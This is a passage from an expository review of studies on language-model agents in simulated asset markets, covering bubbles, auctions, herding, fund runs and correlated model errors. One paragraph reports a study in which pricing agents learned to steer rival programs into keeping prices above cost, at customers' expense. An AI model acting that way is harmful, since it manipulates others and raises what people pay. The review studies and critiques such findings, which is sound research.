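|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.60 | 8.58 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.14 | 5.86 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.23 | 9.17 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more than both GPT-5 Mini and the Qwen3-14B agents in its own market. GPT-5 Mini earned less than the other agents in its market because it was cautious. Neither Gemini-3-Flash nor GPT-5 Mini came close to the roughly 1300 credits that an agent with rational expectations would have earned.

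Heuristic switching describes GPT-5 Mini fairly well but Gemini-3-Flash less well, because Gemini-3-Flash based its forecasts on a changing assessment of what the other participants were doing rather than choosing from a fixed set of rules.

The researchers conclude that Gemini-3-Flash amplified the market's swings and GPT-5 Mini dampened them. The averages support this if the swings are judged by their speed. With Gemini-3-Flash present, the climb was only about half a period shorter than with six Qwen3-14B agents, but the price halved nearly three periods sooner. GPT-5 Mini mostly slowed the climb, so the price stayed too high for longer. It took about 18 periods to rise to its peak and fall to half of it, compared with 12 when Gemini-3-Flash was present. The market with GPT-5 Mini would suit an investor who fears a sudden crash, but not a company that uses the share price to decide which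 projects to fund.

Saxena and colleagues also describe Gemini-3-Flash as exploiting the Qwen3-14B agents, which seems too strong. Pay in this market depends only on accuracy, so one agent's earnings are not taken from another's. The Qwen3-14B agents earned about 18 credits less per period beside Gemini-3-Flash than beside GPT-5 Mini, but the six agents together earned slightly more. Gemini-3-Flash's occasional use of the price formula could help explain its lead over Qwen3-14B. It explains the lead over GPT-5 Mini less well, because GPT-5 Mini had also recognised the original experiment.

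### When accuracy and stability come apart

When the other agents follow trends, 60 is no longer the rational forecast. Tomorrow's price in the asset market depends on what the others will forecast tomorrow, so an agent has to predict those forecasts to be accurate. The pay rule rewards the kind of reasoning that Gemini-3-Flash attempted.

The market would be better off if the sixth agent did not follow the trend. Suppose five agents forecast by extending the recent price trend in a straight line, the sixth always forecasts 60, and a chance event raises the price from 60 to 61. The price then peaks just below 69 and falls, whereas it would pass 900 ten periods later if all six followed the trend. Later swings grow because five trend followers are still enough to make the market unstable, but the first boom is much smaller.

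An agent that holds out loses earnings, however. Four periods after the accident, the price is 67.7. The trend followers miss it by 0.2 and earn 1299 credits each, while the agent that forecast 60 misses by 7.7 and no longer earns anything, even though its forecast is holding back the boom. An agent instructed to earn as much as possible should therefore stop forecasting 60, and a more capable agent should do so sooner. Real Qwen3-14B agents extrapolate more steeply than a straight line, so one agent holding out would restrain them less than in this example.

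Economists noticed a similar conflict among human investors long before language models. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) considered a market in which some investors buy whenever prices rise. Rational speculators can profit by buying early, which starts the price rise that draws in these trend followers. More rational speculators can therefore widen price swings around fundamental value. This result is not general, because rational speculation mostly steadies prices in models with more trading periods.

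The effect of capable agents also depends on which traders they join. In a simulated market from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price stayed closer to fundamental value as language model agents replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. Random traders do not chase a rising price, so the agents could profit by correcting mistakes. Among trend followers, Gemini-3-Flash could earn more by anticipating mistakes than by correcting them.

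An agent can also profit at other people's expense by steering its rivals. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studied agents that set prices for competing sellers. When their rivals were simple programs that undercut them, the agents learned to post high prices that the programs responded to, keeping prices well above cost. The sellers gained, and their customers would have paid more.

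In financial markets, accurate forecasters also attract clients and money, so their forecasts come to count for more. Kopányi, Rabanal and colleagues (2018), in *Can successful forecasters help stabilize asset prices in a learning to forecast experiment?*, tested whether this steadies prices. They put 174 undergraduates, in 29 groups, into the one-period positive-feedback market and replaced the simple average of forecasts with a weighted one:

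weight = exp(−β × recent squared error) / (sum of exp(−β × recent squared error) over all six people).

The recent squared error is an average over the last three periods, and β sets how strongly accuracy affects influence. The experimenters compared equal weights (β = 0), mild weighting (β = 0.1) and strong weighting (β = 5). Someone who usually misses by 0.5 has more than 40 times the influence of someone who usually misses by 1 under strong weighting, but about 8% more under mild weighting.

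Strong weighting seemed to make unstable markets more volatile. Among the groups the researchers classed as unstable, the standard deviation of the price averaged 5.01 with equal weights and 11.33 with strong weighting, an increase of 126%. When prices are far from 60, anyone who forecasts 60 loses influence, and people who extend the trend gain influence. Among the stable groups, mild weighting reduced the average distance from the fundamental price from about 5% to about 3%, though the difference was only marginally significant.

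The evidence for the harmful effect is thin. It comes from four groups under each condition, and the researchers sorted groups into stable and unstable partly by the same price swings they then compared. Across all groups, strong weighting made no significant difference. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that giving the best forecasters more influence will calm a market.

### Markets as ecologies of strategies

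A forecasting strategy's success depends on the other strategies in the market, much as a species' survival depends on the other species around it. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, used this comparison to simulate a share market. They treat a trading strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of the share's worth, trend followers buy when the price is rising, and noise traders act largely at random. The money in each strategy grows or shrinks with its returns, which investors reinvest.

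In a 200-year simulation, the wealth of the three strategies explained 79% of the variation in price volatility. Volatility rose with the wealth of trend followers and fell with that of value investors. The worst episodes came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. This agrees with the arithmetic for mixed groups of forecasters, in which stability depends on how much of the average forecast follows the trend.

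The two markets differ in how crowding affects trend following. In the model of Scholl and colleagues, a strategy's returns generally fall as more money follows it, and near equilibrium this effect is strongest for trend followers. In the forecasting market, trend following becomes more accurate as more agents adopt it, at least until the price turns. The forecasting experiments therefore lack an effect that could limit trend following among agents that trade.

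Language model agents can also change a market's mix of strategies much faster than reinvestment can. A strategy in the simulated market spreads only as its investors grow richer, and investors can hardly tell skill from luck. Scholl and colleagues calculate that it would take about 400 years to confirm a 20% improvement in risk-adjusted returns over holding an American share index. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini changed strategy within a 50-period experiment, without any transfer of money.

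This complicates the same paper's suggestion that regulators could use investors' balance sheets to see which strategies are growing and when a market is becoming fragile. A list of the AI models that funds use would not show which strategies are growing, because the same model can be a fundamentalist in one market and a trend follower in another. Regulators would have to watch how each model forecasts or trades.

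### Other mixtures, and people

Saxena and colleagues found unpredictable outcomes in only one mixture. Their markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one newcomer always formed bubbles, so mixing models does not by itself make the result uncertain. They did not test a market with one bubble-forming agent and five fundamentalists. By the arithmetic above, the price in that market should return to 60 unless at least three of the five fundamentalists change strategy.

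The markets were also small and simple. Each agent supplied a sixth of the average forecast, so one newcomer could affect the price far more than in a large market. All six agents had the same information, and none could use tools, such as a program for testing forecasting rules on past prices. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) uses larger mixed markets, with 24 agents split evenly between two models, but those agents trade instead of only submitting forecasts.

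Nobody appears to have published a study of a forecasting market of this kind that mixes people with language models. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and trained artificial agents bet in the same market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Their bets could not affect whether a finding replicated, so the market lacked the kind of expectations feedback that produces bubbles. In *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, Cominelli, Rho and colleagues varied the number of artificial agents in a market with human traders and measured price bubbles and the traders' emotions, but this was also a trading experiment, not a forecasting one.

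How people would forecast alongside AI agents depends partly on what they expect the agents to do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played guessing games against language models. Those who chose zero, the equilibrium answer, did so because they expected the models to choose it too. Most of them thought the models could work it out, and 36% expected the models to cooperate, but only about ten people gave these explanations, so the percentages mean little. In an asset market, people with the same expectations might forecast 60 and help to keep the price there. But Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stopped forecasting 60 when the other forecasters moved the price away from it, so people who counted on them to steady the price could be wrong in that situation.

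## When agents trade or withdraw money instead of only forecasting

In the forecasting experiments, every forecast moved the price automatically. An agent that trades for itself can affect the price only by placing an order, and it needs cash to buy and shares to sell. Forecasters earned less when they refused to follow a trend, whereas a trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it and keep the cash. Results about forecasts may therefore not apply to trading.

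### Trading a share with a known final value

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a market that economists had long used to study bubbles among human traders. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earns 5% a period, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the organisers buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as cash, so a share is worth 14 in every period.

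In each period, traders submit orders at prices within 20% of the last market price, and a program picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. Nobody can borrow money or sell shares they don't own. Traders also forecast the price up to ten periods ahead for small bonuses, and the language model agents keep notes for themselves from one period to the next.

A share bought at 28 pays an average dividend of 2.5%, half the interest on cash, and loses half its value if the buyer still holds it at the end. A trader who sells at 28 and keeps the cash ends up, on average, with twice as much as one who keeps the share. The only good reason to buy at 28 is the hope of reselling for more.

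Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. They also ran 19 markets with human traders, 342 people in total.

| Traders | Average price | Lowest and highest price | Average forecast for ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 7 to 20 | 14.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 13 to 20 | 15.13 |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 14 to 20 | 17.06 |
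| Mistral Large | 15.17 | 12 to 20 | 17.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 14 to 20 | 25.28 |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 14 to 22 | 19.07 |
| People | 31.31 | 12 to 102 | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly traded near 14. Grok-2's prices rose and then fell back, as prices did in many human markets, but never passed 22. GPT-3.5's prices drifted upwards without a crash. The size of the drift is uncertain because the paper's mean squared error for GPT-3.5 implies prices about 5 away from 14, while its average price and small variation imply less than 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents sold shares for well under 14 early on, although anyone with cash could have made a profit by buying them. Prices in human markets strayed much further from 14 than those in any of the models' markets.

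The GPT-3.5 agents expected the price to reach about 25 within ten periods, but it never did. If a formula had turned their forecasts into prices, the price would have risen part of the way there. In the actual market, trading almost stopped towards the end, perhaps because identical agents all wanted to keep their shares, so few would sell.

Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed markets, each with four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third formed a bubble that peaked lower than bubbles usually do in markets with human traders. Average final wealth differed little between models, ranging from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 674 on average from interest, dividends and the final payment, so trading shifted little money from one model to another.

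The main weakness is the small number of runs, with only three markets per model. In the forecasting experiments, Qwen3-32B formed a bubble in 40% of its markets. A model with that rate would form no bubbles in three markets about one time in five, and would look as stable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why a similar market produced larger bubbles

*Dissecting AI Trading* (April 2026) used almost the same market, shortened to 20 periods, and reached a more worrying conclusion. It tested 14 models. Each single-model market had 20 copies of one model, and each mixed market had two models. In both kinds of market, the price averaged over all models and runs rose above 14 early on and later came back down. The price analysis covers about 3,200 periods, or roughly 160 markets, but the paper doesn't report how many of them used each model.

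Averaging across models explains part of the disagreement. Six of the 14 models kept the price within about 1 of the fundamental value of 14. The hump in the average price came from the others, above all Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini, whose prices were typically more than 10 away from that value. The average over the six models that Henning and colleagues tested would also be above 14, at about 15.5. *Dissecting AI Trading* also counts any price above 14 as a bubble when it analyses the agents' reasoning, so even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's markets in the earlier study would have had some bubble periods.

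Averaging cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o took part in both and had larger errors in the later one. In Henning and colleagues' study, the two models' prices typically missed 14 by less than 1. In the later study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices missed by 4.3 and GPT-4o's by 5.3.

The prompt in *Dissecting AI Trading* calls each agent rational and states that the share is worth exactly 14 at all times, whereas Henning and colleagues left the agents to work out the value themselves. This should have made the later study's markets calmer, but other differences could have made them less calm. Henning and colleagues repeatedly warned the agents that they might get only 14 for shares they had bought for more, and gave an example with a market price of 20. They also kept orders within 20% of the last price, while the later study's published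 prompt sets no upper limit. That prompt shows only the last three periods of market history, which makes a recent rise stand out and can leave out a long calm spell before it.

Nobody appears to have changed these features one at a time, so we can only guess at the effect of each. Running GPT-4o with each prompt in an otherwise identical market would show how much the wording matters.

The wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. *Dissecting AI Trading* also tested added instructions that encouraged or discouraged 20 habits of thought. The reported figures, which appear to be average prices, were 16.96 without added instructions, 22.28 when the prompt encouraged agents to chase price momentum, and 15.44 when it told them to rely on fundamentals instead. The researchers suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. But every agent in a market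 received the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving calming instructions to only a few agents would steady the rest.

The agents extrapolated even without encouragement. When the price had just risen by 10%, they expected it to rise 4 to 6 percentage points more over the next ten periods than they otherwise would have. They also tended to buy when they expected a rise. But they were about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. This habit, which human investors share, is called the disposition effect. It probably held prices down, because it brings in sellers when the market rises.

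Mixing models did not reliably stabilize the market. Prices stayed much closer to 14 when DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini traded together than when GPT-4o Mini traded alone, but some other pairs did about as badly as the more bubble-prone model of the pair did alone.

All of these bubbles are small by the standard of the forecasting experiments. Saxena and colleagues' threshold for a bubble would be a price of 70 in this market, and Llama 3.1 70B's prices were typically around 25. It is too early to credit trading with keeping prices low. None of the five models that formed bubbles in the forecasting market took part in either trading study, and GPT-4o Mini, which formed no bubbles when forecasting, was among the least stable models here.

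### Finding a price without resale

A market can also fail because too few trades take place. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. In Smith's experiment, people who knew only their own costs or valuations soon found the competitive price.

The market has 11 buyers, each with a private maximum price, and 11 sellers, each with a private minimum. Both sets of limits range from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply equals demand at $2.00, where six units change hands and the traders together gain $7.50. A computer picks traders at random, up to 300 times a round. A chosen trader can improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other side, a procedure called a double auction. Each trader can make one deal per round, and there are five rounds.

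Struski and colleagues ran this market ten times with each of three models. The table gives the final-round results. Dispersion is the typical distance of a trade from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
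| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

The least capable model, GPT-5.4 mini, came closest to the competitive price, and only its markets became steadily more orderly, as markets with human traders had. GPT-5.4's agents usually improved their offers by one cent and waited until the two sides had almost met, so the turns often ran out before profitable deals took place. A higher turn limit would probably have allowed more trades, so the result depends partly on that limit. With only three models, the study also can't show that greater capability causes the problem.

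Nobody can resell anything in this market, so it cannot produce a speculative bubble. It does show that agents who each bargain hard for a good price can, as a group, lose a third of the available gains. Jia and Yuan had earlier tried to repeat Smith's experiment with language models, in 2024, and found no convergence.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market is closer to a real exchange. According to *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, language model agents trade there against value investors, momentum traders, market makers and contrarians. Lopez-Lira proposes using it for counterfactual experiments, in which a researcher changes one condition and runs the market again. It is better suited to studying how a given mixture of strategies behaves than to finding out which mixture would arise by itself, because the experimenter decides which types of trader take part.

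### Herding, shared extrapolation and runs

Many agents can sell at once for different reasons. In herding, strictly defined, traders ignore their own information and copy what others have done. In shared extrapolation, each trader independently expects the same price trend to continue. In a self-fulfilling withdrawal, or run, investors take their money out because they expect others to withdraw and leave less for anyone who stays.

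| Behaviour | What the agent reacts to | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Other traders' past actions | Hiding those actions |
| Shared extrapolation | The recent price trend | Hiding the trend, or agents that ignore it |
| Self-fulfilling withdrawal | Withdrawals it expects from others | Making withdrawals harmless to those who stay |

Traders may also act alike simply because they have received the same news. Economists call this spurious herding, since nobody has copied anybody.

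The bubbles in *Dissecting AI Trading* look much more like shared extrapolation than herding. The researchers had another model, from DeepSeek, score the agents' written plans and insights from 0 to 1 for each of the 20 habits of thought. When the price was above 14, the score for momentum trading was about 0.18 higher than at other times, and the score for buying to resell at a higher price was about 0.21 higher. The herding score rose by no more than 0.014. Encouraging agents to herd raised the average price by 0.1, while encouraging momentum trading raised it by 5.3. But these agents saw only prices and total trading volume, so they had no individual actions to copy, and testing for herding requires a market where earlier trades are visible.

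### Whether agents copy earlier trades

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models in a trading experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal of the asset's value, which is right 70% of the time. One trader at a time buys, sells or does nothing. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and a program adjusts the price after each one.

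In one version, the program's pricing rule accounts for the traders' information, so the price fully reflects what earlier trades revealed and copying those trades is never profitable. In another, the rule uses only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value from 50. The program therefore adjusts the price too slowly, and copying can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee ran four sessions of eight trading periods with each of four models in each version. Averaged over the models, agents bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions when the price adjusted fully and in 97% when it adjusted slowly. The professionals did so in 46% and 51% of decisions, respectively. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in one version and 6% in the other, while the models never did. The models differed a lot when the price adjusted fully. Llama 3 followed its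 signals 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 37% of the time, because it often chose not to trade on one of the two signals.

The agents' independence came partly from ignoring useful evidence. In one slow-price session, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Each earlier trade probably came from someone with a signal, so three more purchases than sales were strong evidence that the asset was worth 100. A trader who used this evidence would have valued the asset at 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, and should have bought either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, so it valued the asset at 70 or 30 and would have sold after a bad signal.

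In the slow-price version, copying other traders would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never copied in those cases. They relied only on their own signals, which also explains why they sometimes traded against the crowd when the price adjusted fully. Once the price passes 70, an agent that looks only at its own signal values the asset below its price even when the signal is good.

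The agents did herd, in 47% of decisions, once Hansen and Lee told them when copying was profitable. Their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency, and its standard deviation rose from 6.5 to 14.2. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to give its agents similar instructions, so the absence of herding in the main experiment is weak evidence that agents tuned for profit would not herd.

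The results also depended on the colours of the signals. The main experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, agents followed their signals in only 51% of decisions, and in 25% they bought on a bad signal or sold on a good one. The colours would not have changed the decisions of an agent that only calculated expected values.

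The experiment makes following private signals look safer than it may be in practice, because each trader draws a separate signal and mistaken signals tend to cancel out. Agents that all read the same misleading report could buy together without herding. The program also sets the price directly, so agents can trade without finding a counterparty.

### Withdrawing money from a fund

Investors can start a run without seeing anyone else withdraw. In the game that Anand and colleagues studied, 50 investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them can choose whether to redeem it, meaning take their money out. Anyone who redeems gets 1. To raise that money quickly, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on those who stay. Each of them gets

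payoff = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number of investors who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are.

With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 investors leave, and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors leave, so an investor does best by doing what the others do. When θ is below 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is always best. Between those values, the theory allows both a full run and no run.

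Anand and colleagues compared two types of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries its options and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. The researchers trained a group of 30 of these investors 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each time. The second was DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons before answering. Each R1 investor read the rules and decided once, without practice, and the researchers repeated this experiment three times.

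The Q-learning investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The R1 investors split at middle values of θ, although they had identical prompts and a temperature of zero. Their written reasoning showed that they correctly calculated how many withdrawals would make staying unprofitable but disagreed about what the others would do. They stayed if they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for the group, and left if they expected a run, gave both choices even odds, or prepared for the worst.

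The researchers then added the risk of default by making the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. R1's decisions hardly changed, but the Q-learning investors left far too often, even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did.

Their learning rule explains the mistake. After each round, the program updates its estimate for the option it chose:

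new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so that staying earns 1.6 on average. Each default cuts an investor's estimate of that payoff by 10%, and five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from leaving. The chance of defaults in any given five rounds in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but over a long training period it will eventually happen. The investor then leaves and seldom finds out that staying pays more, because it experiments less as training continues. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The investor's departure also lowers the payoff for those who remain.

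When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the Q-learning investors no longer withdrew in cases where staying was clearly better. Slower learning delayed these withdrawals but did not prevent them.

For the R1 investors, less exact information made the outcome more predictable. In another version without default risk, each investor received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of its true value. At a true value of 0.55, the 30 R1 investors no longer disagreed about how the others would decide. All of them reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, which is about 0.57 in theory. Sixteen left and 14 stayed because their estimates fell on different sides of the threshold.

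The evidence on language models here comes from one model, R1, and three repetitions. R1's decisions also depended on the prompt's wording. Fewer R1 investors withdrew when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund, while a plain-language story about a fund gave much the same results as the original equations. All the investors also decided at the same time. In a real run, some investors can see others leave before they choose, and prices may already be falling, so herding and extrapolation from the price trend could both make withdrawals worse.

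## Similar agents and errors that do not average out

The 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 in the fund experiment had identical prompts but disagreed about whether to withdraw. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini come from different companies, yet copies of either model kept the asset's price at or very near 60. Which models a market's agents use is therefore a poor guide to whether the agents will make mistakes together.

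### What agents can have in common

| What the agents share | What it means | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | They run on the same trained network | Their decisions, as with the R1 investors |
| Internal representation | They turn market data into the same features | How much weight each feature gets |
| Forecast | They predict the same number | How they arrived at it |
| Error | They miss in the same direction at the same time | The model, and the size of the miss |

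Agreement between forecasters is a problem only when they tend to err in the same direction, and forecasts can move together even when their errors do not. Suppose a price varies between 20 and 100, and two forecasters each miss it by about 1 for unrelated reasons. Their forecasts are almost perfectly correlated because both follow the price, but their errors are uncorrelated and partly cancel when the forecasts are averaged.

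Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, separate shared representations from shared forecasts. In their model, an agent converts the state of the market into a list of features and then multiplies each feature by a weight to get a forecast. They measure how far apart two agents are at each step, averaged over many market states, and show that

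forecast distance ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × representation distance

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Agents with nearly the same features and weights must therefore forecast alike. But suppose two agents both notice only the latest price change and the dividend yield. If one relies on the price change and the other on the yield, the first is a trend follower and the second is close to a fundamentalist, although their representations are identical. Neither can react to anything outside those two features, such as the company's debts.

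Qiu and Han expect such common blind spots to stay hidden in calm markets and to make agents act alike under stress. They also expect the danger to begin well before representations become identical. Their inequality doesn't establish either point. In a crash, the trend follower expects a further fall while the other agent sees a high yield and expects a recovery, so they disagree more than before. To test the idea, Qiu and Han propose exposing two groups of agents to large shocks. The groups' forecasts would be equally diverse in normal times, but one group's representations would be more diverse than the other's. Their draft reports no results from this test, so a separate danger from shared representations is still a hypothesis.

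### Why a larger crowd does not remove a shared error

Let each of N agents make an error that averages zero over time and has variance σ², and let the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

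Adding agents shrinks only the first term. The second doesn't depend on N, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross, Eric So and colleagues, calls it a risk floor. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error when each agent's error has a standard deviation of 10 euros.

| Correlation between errors | 6 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
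| 0 | 4.08 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 3.30 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 7.64 | 7.11 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

If the agents' errors are independent, going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes their average forecast ten times as accurate, but if the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the same increase makes it about 4% more accurate.

A group of N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ does as well as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ however large the group. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of language models in a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. Their models had gone through Direct Preference Optimization, a form of training that teaches a model to favour the answers raters preferred. At that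 correlation, ten agents do about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty agents do hardly better. The ten-agent market scored 67.6%, below the 70.2% of an agent working alone.

Forecasters also miss together when an outcome surprises everybody, so a correlation of 0.70 doesn't by itself prove that the shared errors come from similarities between the models. Begin and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between models that differed only in preference training, and found that this training raised the correlation by 0.24 to 0.46. Mixing different models lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. By the formula, that makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4.

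The formula leaves out errors that never vary. If every agent always forecasts 10 euros too high, the variance of the average error is zero, but the average forecast is still wrong by 10 euros. The common error that researchers calculate in laboratory markets also includes this shared bias.

The formula also covers only one period, whereas expectations feedback carries errors forward. Suppose everyone in the one-period positive-feedback market forecasts the last price plus a new error each period. The average error moves the price, and the next forecasts start from that new price. In the long run, the variance of the price is b²/(1 − b²), or 9.8, times that of the average error, so its standard deviation is about 3.1 times as large. With 10,000 agents and independent errors of 10 euros, the price would typically differ from 60 by about 0.3 euros. With a correlation of 0.5, it would differ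 by about 22 euros, even without outside news.

### Shared mistakes among capable models

The size of the risk floor depends on how strongly models' errors are correlated. The largest comparisons use multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

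Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This could be partly because accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, and a hard question may have one especially tempting wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give some reason to think that the questions are not the main cause. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by both being right. More capable models were still more similar to each other, while similarity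 was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones. The trend with capability was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the finding about preference training.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. Some of the shortfall comes from giving weaker models an equal vote rather than from correlated errors.

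Models may differ more in economic forecasts, where they have no list of options to choose from. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, created 6,032 agents to imitate households and 435 to imitate experts, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. The household agents received the personal details and earlier expectations of real survey respondents. The expert agents covered every combination of 29 real forecasters' expectations, three sources of knowledge and five levels of confidence. Both groups predicted how events such as a rise in interest rates would affect inflation and unemployment.

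The agents' forecasts and reasons varied, but less than those of real people. About 93% of the expert agents expected higher interest rates to reduce inflation, whereas a third of the household agents expected inflation to rise. When Lin and colleagues removed parts of the agents' instructions one at a time, the earlier expectations mattered most for reproducing the differences among people. Much of the variety therefore came from what the researchers told the agents. Copies of one model that all read the same price history in a market would lack that source of variety.

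### Whether capability makes trading more alike

Ross and colleagues looked for shared behaviour in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between the price and the fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They then estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap and set that corrective part of its trades aside. For example, if the price is 100 and the fair value is 120, buying because of the gap is corrective, but buying more because the price has been rising is part of the remainder.

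The researchers calculated the correlation between these remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning (t = 4.88) or by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots (t = 3.94). A t-statistic above about 2 usually counts as significant. Having the same provider did not significantly affect the correlation. The risk floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

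Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. One weak model that trades erratically would produce six low correlations and could create much of the trend. The number of models, seven, better reflects how much evidence there is, and the t-statistics overstate it. The two measures of capability also rank one of the models listed in the appendix very differently. GPT-5.4 nano is second from the bottom on the test and third from the top in users' votes.

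The evidence on providers is weaker still. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven the researchers used, only three of the 21 pairs share a provider. Finding no effect in three pairs is little evidence that there is none, especially since Kim and colleagues found one in both of their much larger samples. The panel is too small to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

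The remainders are also hard to interpret as errors, because they include every reaction to the trend, volatility and analysts' views, and some of those reactions may be sensible. If two models both trade less when volatility is high, their remainders will be correlated even though neither has made a mistake.

More capable models could also have more correlated remainders merely because they behave less randomly. Suppose two models share a reaction with a variance of 1, and each adds its own random variation, also with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5 and the risk floor is 1. If the random variance falls to 0.25 in better models, the correlation rises to 0.8, but the floor is still 1. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs the fall in variance. In their panel, correlation rises with capability, but they report a single floor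 for all the models together, so it is unclear whether better models raise it.

### A market with a good signal and a misleading one

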